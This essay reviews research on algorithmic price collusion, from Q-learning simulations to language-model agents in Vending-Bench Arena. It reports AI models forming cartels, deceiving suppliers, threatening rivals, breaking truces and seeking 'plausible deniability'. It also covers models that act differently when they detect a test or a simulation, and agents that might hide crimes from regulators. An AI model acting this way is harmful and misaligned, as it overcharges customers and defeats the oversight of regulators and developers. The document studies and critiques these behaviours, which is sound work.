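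An agent that is faithful to its firm may still be unsafe. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI henchmen might hide their crimes even from their own principals, to give those principals plausible deniability, and might bribe or intimidate officials. Regulators are overseers in the wider sense, so an agent could resist an overseer out of loyalty to its firm. Nothing of this kind happened in the pricing simulations, where agents could only set prices.

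O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law already treats other artificial actors this way. Courts can dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest where AI systems exercise government power. They are unsure when to require such agents elsewhere and which laws the agents should have to follow, although they give priority to core areas such as criminal law.

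The proposal would do little about tacit collusion. Many laws refer to intentions, which may not apply to software, so O'Keefe and colleagues provisionally use a simple test of whether a person who acted the same way would probably be breaking the law. An agent that proposed a price to a competitor would fail this test, but two agents that kept prices high merely by watching each other would pass it under the American law that Harrington describes, because people may legally do the same. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law-following agents would not be morally perfect, because many immoral acts are legal, often for good reason.

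Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the proposal is legally workable but doubts that it is technically feasible. One of her concerns is the difference between the letter of the law and its spirit. An agent that optimizes for the letter may choose the permitted strategy closest to the forbidden one and still defeat the law's purpose. An agent that follows the spirit has to judge what that purpose is, which takes the kind of moral and social reasoning the proposal was supposed to avoid. This would be hard in pricing. If antitrust law is meant to protect customers from collusive prices, an agent that follows its spirit should refuse to collude tacitly. Its own opinion about what the law should cover would then lead it to give up profits that its firm could lawfully earn.

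Her other concern is "performative compliance", in which agents obey the law during tests and break it when supervision weakens. She cites experiments in which language models changed their behavior when they recognized that they were being tested, and others in which agents resorted to blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current techniques can't guarantee law-following behavior, and Hernandez Delgado adds that they give no technical reason to think it is easier to achieve than other kinds of alignment. She is right about this, but it is a reason to monitor such agents closely, not to prefer henchmen. The discussion is still at an early stage, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology as "plausibly desirable".

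How well a pricing agent obeys its firm makes little difference to customers. Better intent alignment would help the shop that forgot to deduct refunds, but it would not lower a price that both sellers are happy with, and it might raise that price if the agents became better at finding what their firms want. Law-following agents would protect customers only as far as lawmakers and courts have chosen to, and American courts have mostly concluded that they can't protect customers from tacit collusion.

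## The case that collusion is a side effect of imperfect learning

Both readings so far assume that the sellers have learned a strategy for keeping prices high. But learning programs also arrive at high prices in markets where no such strategy can work. Some of these programs have no memory, so they can't respond to a rival's price cut. Others give future profit no weight, so the prospect of retaliation can't deter them from cutting prices. These programs probably charge too much because the learning process never leads them to the lower price that would earn more.

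### Learning only from prices already tried

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated a very simple market of this kind. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to produce, and each chooses from 100 permitted prices. Customers buy from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 10, and split evenly when the prices are equal. The monopoly price is therefore 10. Under competition the price would be 2.03 or 2.13, the two lowest permitted prices above cost.

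Each seller keeps an estimate of the profit from charging each price for a single period. It always charges the price with the highest estimate, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit it just earned. All the estimates start between 10 and 20, although no seller can earn more than 8. Every price therefore earns less than its estimate at first, which leads the seller to try others. Programmers call these high starting estimates optimistic initialization and use them to make a program explore without random choices.

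In one run, both sellers settled at a price of 8.89 and never changed it again. Each earned about 3.45 per period. Either could have taken the whole market and earned 6.79 by charging 8.79, the next price down. But each seller's estimate of the profit from charging 8.79 had fallen below 3.45. This can only have resulted from earlier attempts at that price, mostly in periods when the rival was cheaper and the seller sold nothing. An estimate that starts at 15 falls below 3.45 after 14 attempts without a sale. After that, the seller had no reason to try 8.79 again, so its estimate stayed wrong.

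This trap disappears if the sellers also learn about prices they did not charge. A seller that knows the demand and sees its rival's price can calculate what every other price would have earned in the same period. Asker and colleagues also tested a weaker version, in which the seller knows only that customers don't buy more when a price goes up. They ran each version 100 times.

| What the sellers learn from | Lowest final price | Median final price | Highest final price |
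|---|---|---|---|
| Only the profit from the price they charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| That profit, and the fact that higher prices don't increase sales | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
| The calculated profit from every price | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, expect real pricing software to fall somewhere between the first and last rows, because even a simple shopkeeper can infer something about other prices from the sales at one. They also ran versions in which the sellers remembered the last prices and gave weight to future profit. In these versions, even sellers that could calculate the profit from every price settled on prices above the competitive level, though well below those of sellers that couldn't. The researchers compared these results with those of sellers that couldn't retaliate, and concluded that a significant part of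 the price increase had nothing to do with punishment.

### Errors that keep two sellers in step

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out mathematically how two sellers' errors can reinforce each other. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Two players have $2 each and decide whether to invest it in a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor g and then divided equally. If g is 1.8 and both invest, each gets $3.60. If neither invests, each keeps $2. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other player ends up with $3.80. Keeping the money always pays 20 cents more than investing it, just as undercutting a rival pays more in a single period than charging the monopoly price.

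Two Q-learners without any memory should therefore learn to keep their money. In simulations with a high g, they spent most of their time investing. Their behavior went through a cycle, which is easiest to follow if we leave aside the value of later periods:

1. While both players invest, each one's estimate for investing stays close to $3.60.
2. Now and then a player keeps its money as a random experiment and gets $3.80. Its estimate for keeping rises until keeping becomes its regular choice.
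3. The other player soon switches as well, and both now get $2. Their estimates for keeping fall quickly, because they update them in almost every period.
4. They rarely invest at this stage, so their estimates for investing remain close to the old value. Investing soon has the higher estimate again, and both go back to it.

The players compare the payoff when both invest with the payoff when both keep, even though keeping gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Banchio and Mantegazza call this mechanism spontaneous coupling, because the estimates of two independent programs become correlated through the game they share. It can occur without retaliation, even if the players can't observe each other.

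More experimentation removes it, but possibly a great deal more. For players that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza show that cooperation is certain to disappear once the share of random choices reaches

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

in a continuous-time approximation of the game. This is 18 percent for g = 1.2 and two thirds for g = 1.8, where there is more to gain from cooperating. Programs that update their estimates for all actions at the same speed are immune. The same mechanism can sustain high prices in a market like that of Asker and colleagues, and it can lead advertisers' bidding programs to divide up search keywords instead of competing for them.

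It is less clear how long such collusion lasts. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) treats it as a short-run phenomenon. Inflated estimates can interrupt a round of undercutting and send both sellers back to higher prices, which looks like a regular cycle. But the paper concludes that high prices persist because of a random walk, an accumulation of random steps, rather than these cycles.

### Too little exploration

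According to Chica and colleagues, a 2023 paper by the economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attributes seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated programs. Bichler and colleagues cite a later study by Abada and co-authors, which found no collusion among Q-learners that made enough random choices.

The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a single seller with no rivals may settle permanently on the wrong price if it doesn't know the demand, even when it experiments optimally. Chica and colleagues prove something similar for several competing Q-learners whose tables start with zeros. If they all happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, they never try undercutting each other and so never learn that it is profitable. The proof also works for the competitive price, so chance can decide which price the sellers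 get stuck at. Because the proof relies on one particular sequence of choices, it shows that this can happen but not that it is likely.

The type of program also matters. Bichler's group tested several bandit algorithms, which track how well each price has done and otherwise ignore past prices. Most reached the competitive price or one close to it. The exception was UCB, which gives extra credit to prices it has rarely tried. UCB sellers kept prices high when there were only a few of them and all used the same version. Earlier research suggests this happens because they try out prices in a correlated way. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly became competitive.

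### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the 2020 simulations, accept that programs can arrive at high prices by mistake. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs are just missing opportunities to earn more. They argue that their own sellers colluded genuinely and that the results of Asker and colleagues depend on optimistic initialization.

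To show this, they simulated a market like Asker's, with a cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 permitted prices. One group of sellers used optimistic initialization, and the other started with neutral estimates and explored through random choices, as in 2020. Without memory, the optimistic sellers again settled on high prices. The randomly exploring sellers almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost.

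The researchers then let the sellers remember the last pair of prices and varied the discount factor. Optimistic sellers charged high prices even when the discount factor was close to zero. Randomly exploring sellers charged competitive prices when the discount factor was low and earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit when it was high enough. They also retaliated against forced price cuts, unlike the optimistic sellers that were memoryless or impatient.

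Asker's group is more skeptical that experimentation lowers prices. When they added random choices to their optimistic sellers, for twice as long as those sellers had originally needed to settle, prices fell only somewhat. This is compatible with the 2023 results of Calvano and colleagues, who also find that prices approach cost only as random exploration gains weight relative to the optimistic start.

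The comparison of discount factors is the best part of this defense. A program that fails to discover profitable price cuts should do so whether or not it is patient, as the optimistic sellers did. The randomly exploring sellers colluded only when they were patient enough that collusion could be worthwhile. This doesn't yet prove that retaliation keeps their prices high.

### Testing whether retaliation holds prices up

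To examine that question, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the 2020 market, with random exploration, for two million periods each. They then froze the tables, so the sellers kept setting prices but stopped learning. The average collusion index was 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the other responded with the familiar price cut in 1,013 of the pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier behavior in 1,006.

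Next, they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. A higher price benefits the rival, so a scheme that punishes only undercutting would not respond to it. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, before both recovered. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction in the same market. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), they saw it even among programs that had learned to charge less than the competitive price.

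We also learn little about the sellers from the recovery. Once the tables are frozen, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle on one pair or repeat a cycle forever. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same final pair or cycle, so the sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers produced a return in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained sellers, although the random tables took almost three times as long.

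These two findings are weaker evidence against a punishment scheme than they may appear. Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price if their last prices were equal and the competitive price if they were not. If either raises or lowers its price, both charge the competitive price for one period and then return to the monopoly price. These sellers react to price increases and always return to the same price, yet undercutting is unprofitable if their discount factor is above about 0.65. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to price increases. Calvano and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that the grim trigger does so, though they found it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

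How sellers behave outside their own pair is more revealing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took sellers from different runs, switched off their learning, and matched them at random 2,000 times. The collusion index fell by 80 percent, from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so different pricing habits don't explain the drop. The 2020 paper also reported that collusion collapsed when sellers met new partners, but its sellers kept learning and collusion partly recovered. With learning switched off, the test shows that sellers had learned almost nothing that worked with a new partner.

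In another test, each trained seller was paired with a new partner, a program that followed the grim trigger and started from a high price. Of the 2,048 trained sellers, 77 percent undercut it within four periods and lost the high price for good. This shows that their tables contained no general rule for cooperating with such a partner, though they might have learned to cooperate if they had been given a chance to adapt. The tables were large enough for such a rule, since the researchers wrote two working punishment strategies by hand into tables of the same size.

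The most important test is whether a seller could earn more by changing its prices. On average, a seller that cut its price for one period gained 0.035 at once and then lost 0.208 through the rival's reaction. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, which agrees with the 2020 results. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best plan for changing prices over many periods against each frozen rival, taking its reactions into account. This plan would increase the seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have earned more.

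Such opportunities exist because the sellers have little experience of unusual situations. As random choices become rarer during training, the sellers see the same few price pairs repeatedly, and large parts of their tables stay almost as they were at the start. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of these neglected entries makes the rival charge 1.925 again after it has charged 1.925 and been undercut at 1.66. The other seller could then keep charging 1.66 and earn 0.412 in every period, about 28 percent more than when both charge 1.775. The researchers reasoned that a finer price grid, with the same amount of training, would leave the sellers with even less experience per entry and weaken coordination. As they expected, the index fell, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

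This need not contradict the 2020 paper's finding that sellers played best responses in about half of its runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that paper as checking only single price changes, which could miss a profitable plan with several steps. They also trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, in case their own fixed training time was too short for the sellers to finish learning. The best plan still gained 10.4 percent, though five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

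How much this weakens the case for genuine collusion depends on what we expect punishment to achieve. No pricing program could find the best plan without knowing its rival's whole table, and people also collude without checking every possible way to cheat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence "incomplete", which seems right, because the retaliation would make a simple price cut unprofitable but does not make the high price each seller's best choice.

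### Learned punishment in newer algorithms

All of these sellers used tables. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied a more modern method called soft actor-critic, which uses two neural networks. One estimates how profitable different prices would be, given the last pair of prices, and the other learns to choose prices from these estimates. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, so the seller doesn't have to try every combination separately. The seller can choose any price within a range instead of one of 15 fixed prices.

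Frick ran 100 simulations of the 2020 market for 50,000 periods each, or about six years if prices changed every hour. On average, the sellers gained about 30 percent of the extra profit available from collusion. Frick then stopped the learning and made each seller cut its price for one period. In 36 percent of these tests, the cut was unprofitable. In those cases, the rival responded with a low price for one period, and then the two sellers matched each other's prices as they rose again. When Frick extended the cut to five periods, 83 percent of those unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable.

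A run that Frick presents as representative looks more like deliberate punishment than anything in the study by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Both sellers gradually returned to the high price after a small price cut, but after a large one they moved to a price close to the competitive level and stayed there. Not every run had a second, lower price at which the sellers could settle, but in the runs that did, they did not always return to high prices.

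The 36 percent figure does not by itself show that sellers learned to punish price cuts. The share of unprofitable cuts was even higher, at 41 percent, after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. A seller already charging the competitive price gains nothing by changing it, so a cut can be unprofitable without any punishment. The evidence for learned punishment is that some cuts were still unprofitable after prices had risen, together with how rivals reacted to those cuts. Profitable cuts typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent or less, so sellers lost little by not making them.

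Frick did not calculate the best plan with many price changes, so we don't know whether these sellers would pass the test that the Q-learners failed. Modern methods don't always produce punishment either. Frick reports that proximal policy optimization, another common algorithm, reached more than 80 percent of the possible profit gain in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally.

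### What imperfect learning does to the other two readings

If optimizers find harmful strategies unprompted, we would expect a seller to retaliate after a price cut. In the earlier invented example, observing retaliation raised the probability of a reward-punishment scheme from 57 to 92 percent, assuming that retaliation had only a 10 percent chance of occurring without such a scheme. The tests on frozen sellers show that retaliation can also occur when the high price is not a best choice for either seller, so 10 percent is too low. If the chance is 60 percent instead, observing retaliation raises the probability of a scheme only to 67 percent.

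Some of the evidence still holds. High prices depended on patience in two different markets, and some of Frick's sellers learned responses that would make simple price cuts unprofitable. Sellers can evidently learn by trial and error that a particular move leads to lower profit later. But Carlsmith's version of the power-seeking argument is about systems that plan with a model of the world. A seller that overlooks a plan worth 17.5 percent of its profit, against a rival it has faced two million times, is weak evidence of instrumental planning. The high price may serve the seller's goal without the seller having chosen it for that reason.

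The claim that colluding agents faithfully serve their firms also needs qualifying, because a program can have exactly the objective its firm wants and still pursue it badly. Harrington's imaginary managers had no reason to intervene when their profits rose, but a manager who learned that a better program could earn 17.5 percent more against the same rival would have a reason to replace the old one. If both firms did this, they might lose the high price, because each firm earns part of its profit only because the other firm's program fails to exploit it. So these programs do not fully maximize their firms' profits, though this failure can leave both firms richer than competition would.

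### Does the mechanism matter to customers?

When two sellers charge 1.775, customers lose the same amount whether the sellers hold that price through threats of retaliation or by mistake. Abada and co-authors are right that the harm comes from the price. An authority can measure the damage without looking inside the programs.

The mechanism matters more when the authority wants to lower the price. Harrington's proposed ban on programs that punish competitors for low prices would not affect the sellers in Asker's first experiment, because they have no memory and punish nobody. Giving such sellers better information about demand and their rival's prices might help, because they could then calculate the gain from undercutting. But patient sellers with a memory could use the same information to detect price cuts and retaliate.

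Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest disrupting the pairs instead, for example by bringing in a new competitor or retraining the programs. In their experiment, switching partners immediately removed most of the overcharge, but the sellers could no longer learn. In the 2020 simulations, rematched sellers could still learn and soon recovered most of their lost profit, so an authority might have to repeat the disruption regularly.

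## Whether language-model agents collude knowingly

A Q-learner can stay at a high price because it hasn't explored enough to learn that a lower one would earn more. If agents built on large language models also keep prices high, this explanation is less convincing, because their training text discusses price wars and cartels, and they can reason about a rival's reaction before setting any prices. They also write down much of that reasoning.

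A language-model agent might keep its price high because it expects its rival to retaliate against a price cut, and that expectation would be enough to make the high price strategic. The agent might also recognize that it is colluding and that this may be illegal, yet continue. Experiments provide some evidence of both, in quite different settings.

### Two pricing agents that cannot talk

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasts 300 periods. In every period, an agent sees its marginal cost, a note that discourages extremely high prices, and the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits. It doesn't see the demand function, and nobody tells it that its rival is a program. It explains its reasoning, writes down plans and insights,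 and sets a price. The plans and insights go into its next prompt because the model otherwise has no memory between periods. The agents cannot exchange messages.

The researchers first checked which models could set a sensible price without a rival. GPT-4 earned 99 percent of the maximum profit in almost every period after the first 100, and the other four models did much worse. Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of three runs. One refusal included the objection that its advice could take advantage of consumers.

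Every prompt in the main experiment made the user's long-run profit the top priority, and the prompts differed only in the next few lines. One prompt, P1, told the agent to explore many strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. Another, P2, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. The researchers ran each version 21 times with GPT-4.

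With P2, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.689, for a collusion index of 0.48. P1 led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to near-monopoly profits. The researchers repeated P1 with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found an average price of 1.79 (an index of 0.70), although the median was only 1.72. The agents reached these prices within 300 periods, far sooner than Q-learners do.

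Ignorance of demand doesn't explain the high prices. Asker's sellers typically ended up near the competitive price once they knew that higher prices don't increase sales, and GPT-4 knew this too. When the researchers asked P1 agents whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales, the agents consistently said yes, yet they charged the highest prices.

Some of the pricing still looks like error, because a price above the monopoly level benefits neither seller. If both GPT-5.2 sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, they would have captured about 89 percent of the possible gain in profit. They captured 43 percent on average, so their prices must have varied widely between runs, between periods or between the two sellers.

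### Reasoning about price wars

The agents' plans give some idea of why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They compared these with reference sentences and classed 221 as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from P1 agents.

The researchers tested whether an agent's written plans affect the prices it sets. They went back to an early period of each run, replaced the agent's plans with one of three sentences about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the agents charged an average of 0.039 more than they had in the original runs, or about 0.09 on the collusion index. The effect was larger for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020), perhaps because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars.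 Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038.

The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so erasure alone can't explain the difference of 0.077 between the two kinds of sentences. That difference must come from what the sentences said, which is good evidence that the agents act on what they write about their rivals. This effect accounts for only part of the high prices, because fewer than three sentences in a thousand mention a price war, and 0.039 is small compared with the gap of more than 0.2 between the average P2 price and the competitive one.

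In practice, the agents retaliated weakly. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent responded to its rival's last price. If the rival had charged 0.10 less, a P1 agent charged about 0.01 less in the next period and a P2 agent about 0.002 less. This is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, as the researchers say, but such a scheme would deter very little. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts its price to 1.66 for a single period, which earns it an extra 0.075. If the other responds as P1 agents did on average and then gradually returns to its old price, the first seller loses only about 0.03. A sudden large cut might provoke a harsher response than the average response, but the researchers did not test this by forcing price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues had. When they matched a P1 agent with a P2 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more.

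So an agent may keep its price high to avoid a price war that its rival would not start. Unlike Asker's memoryless sellers, the agent has a strategic reason for its price, based on what it expects the rival to do, but that expectation may be wrong.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' high prices depended on patience, as those of some Q-learners had. They used a third prompt, P3, to tell agents that it is always better to receive profit sooner than later. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost the same as with P2. This resembles the spurious collusion of impatient sellers, but the instruction was too vague to show whether the cause was the same. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers to be paid sooner and would still gain from colluding. The agents' plans also became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that telling the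 agents to value later profit less prompted them to think more about the future.

The agents' sensitivity to wording suggests that they didn't derive their strategy from the goal alone, because then they should have charged roughly the same under P1 and P2. The researchers found the same sensitivity in simulated auctions. Bidders reminded that low bids mean higher profits often bid well below what the item was worth to them, while bidders reminded that high bids win more often bid almost the full value. Fish and colleagues don't know what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. The agents may have worked out that a price war would lose them money, or they may be repeating what managers and business writers commonly advise.

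### Agents with a private channel

The evidence that agents collude knowingly is clearer when they can exchange messages. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes a Bertrand pricing game with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche, which would have divided up the market as well as fixed prices.

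These agents formed a cartel, and their messages are the overt communication that Harrington found missing between learning programs.

Anthropic then removed the private channel. The agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. The evidence for this is weaker. Sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete, so to tell the difference we would need to know how far above 10 the price was. Anthropic doesn't report this, the number of runs, or the models used. In its other experiments, similar agents often made identical choices without agreeing on them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards even though they could communicate. The identical prices might have a similar cause.

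### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Agents in these experiments could do little except set prices. The startup Andon Labs gives models a whole business to run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version of this test, in which a model operates a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest), sets prices and pays daily fees. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

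Vending-Bench Arena puts several such businesses at the same location. The models can email, trade with and pay one another. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, they know that the other sellers are AI systems, but human names conceal which model runs which machine. They can also report a competitor to management for unfair behavior. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The market is therefore close to the one Bertrand originally described.

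Balances from the single-player and Arena versions are not comparable. No rival models take part in the single-player version, so its balances are not evidence of whether collusion is profitable. In that version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism, and Anthropic's later model Opus 5 reached $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. In the Arena round of 24 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400. Opus 5 had about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had about $3,200.

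### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Opus 4.6 organized a cartel in the Arena in early 2026. It recruited all three competitors, including another Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the unofficial site Claude World. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model praised its own pricing coordination, according to Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Opus also directed rivals to expensive suppliers, Futurism reports. When a competitor ran out of Kit Kats, Opus raised the price of its own by 75 percent.

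Andon Labs reports that two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, behaved similarly. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon found none of the other deceptive or controlling behavior. Claude Fable 5, the next model it describes, partly returned to the old pattern. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

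| Claude model | Price-fixing | Attempts to control rivals | Finish in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Formed cartels | Used their position as suppliers to dictate a competitor's prices | Opus 4.7 lost to GPT-5.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | Accepted proposals; formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other simulations | Threatened price wars, but no leverage through supply | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
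| Fable 5 | Made every proposal in five Arena runs; formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations | Planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Proposed and joined agreements | Bulk discounts tied to rivals' prices | Behind GPT-5.6 Sol |

The figures of 9 and 4 out of 12 come from other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, not from the Arena. They are only suggestive, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if both models were equally inclined to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to propose a cartel. After accounting for this, Andon still found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

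Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model joined. Breaking a truce deceives a rival, but if the truce kept prices high, customers gain when it ends. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much like Opus 5 at least once. According to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. Sol then sold its own for $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take most of the customers.

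### What the agents knew

Sol's maneuver would make no sense for a seller that had not discovered undercutting, because it depended on knowing that undercutting works, and works best when all the other sellers have promised not to do it.

Opus 4.8 was more explicit about its strategy. In one run, it considered whether others could report it for "collusion", decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and agreed to the plan. It raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly." It frequently threatened other sellers with a price war if they left the agreed price. In one message, Opus 4.8 warned a competitor that it and its partner had far larger reserves, and promised to hold its price if the competitor returned to the old one.

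That is an explicit reward-punishment scheme. With Q-learners, researchers had only ambiguous reactions to forced price cuts as evidence, whereas Opus 4.8 stated the condition, the penalty and the reward. What a model writes doesn't always reliably show why it acts, but messages to competitors are also actions, and the model raised its prices as it had said it would.

The agents also sometimes recognized that their conduct was wrong. Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing because it was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation." Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and observed that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability." According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act and later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between sellers.

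Imperfect learning therefore can't explain the Arena cartels, although it may explain some high prices there. Without any agreement, Opus 4.8 priced Coke far above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price even after sales had stopped, calling this "premium positioning." The same model could collude deliberately and overcharge by mistake, so its prices alone don't establish collusion.

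### The dispute over "whatever it takes"

The agents had unusual instructions. Claude World reports that Andon Labs told them to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance. The Arena prompt also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the safety testing of Mythos Preview. Commentators disagree about how much of the agents' misconduct these instructions excuse.

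One view is that the agents did what they were told. Gay Pages writes of Opus 4.6 that "it followed the instructions." Taken literally, "whatever it takes" covers price-fixing. The simulation also let competitors email one another, and Opus 4.8 found no rule against coordination when it considered the question. An agent could reasonably conclude that cartels were allowed in the simulation, as bluffing is in poker. If so, the agents that formed cartels were faithfully maximizing an objective that somebody had set with few limits.

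The opposing view is that such a phrase no more permits crime than a firm's wish to maximize profit does, and that a language model should understand this. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 could identify the boundary but worked around it as long as there was money to be made. Fable 5 is an even better example because it had concluded that being in a simulation did not make price-fixing acceptable.

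The instruction weakens any claim that the agents came up with cartels entirely unprompted. Nobody suggested a cartel, but the instruction encouraged the agents to consider every available means, and the threat of shutdown added pressure. The instruction can't fully explain the collusion, though, because models in the same simulation behaved so differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. Fable 5 itself refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to get it to, although "whatever it takes" would cover fraud. The instruction reveals differences between the models that come from their training.

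Anthropic's pricing agents also formed a cartel, apparently after being told only to maximize profit, which suggests that the stronger wording isn't necessary. A more direct test would be to repeat the Arena runs with one added sentence requiring the business to obey competition law. If the cartels disappeared, that would strongly support the view that the agents were following instructions.

### Awareness of the simulation

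The models often knew that their customers were simulated. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway." Andon Labs thinks this awareness helped the models rationalize what they did, since a cartel in a simulation doesn't overcharge any real people.

This limits what we can learn from the Arena about real shops. Suppose one agent would fix prices anywhere, and another would do so only in a simulation, which it treats as a game. Both would form cartels in the Arena just as readily, so the result barely helps us tell them apart. We would learn more about how agents treat real customers from a simulation the agents couldn't distinguish from reality, or from records of businesses they actually run.

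Awareness of the simulation didn't always make the models behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what penalties the simulation might contain and once declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules." Andon contrasts this with the ethical reasons that earlier Claude models gave for refusing. The two kinds of refusal look identical in a count of cartels. But an agent that refuses for fear of penalties, which O'Keefe and colleagues would call a henchman, would probably be more willing to collude if it were less likely to get caught.

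Fable 5 lied to suppliers and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud. Andon similarly speculates that the model's limits reflect how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. There are simpler explanations. The word "fraud" names a crime, whereas coordination with a competitor can be hard to distinguish from ordinary business conversation, and developers may have trained the model more thoroughly against fraud. Andon also warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

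### Success without collusion

GPT-5.5's success in the Arena suggests that cartels are not the best way to make money there. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article relays a post by Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI and has an interest in the result. But Andon's own reports confirm that GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without ever accepting an invitation to collude.

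A seller can also profit from a cartel without joining it, by undercutting the members' prices. GPT-5.5 may have benefited this way when Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed to keep their prices up. If so, its success depended partly on its rivals' collusion, and all the models, including GPT-5.5, might have earned less if none had colluded.

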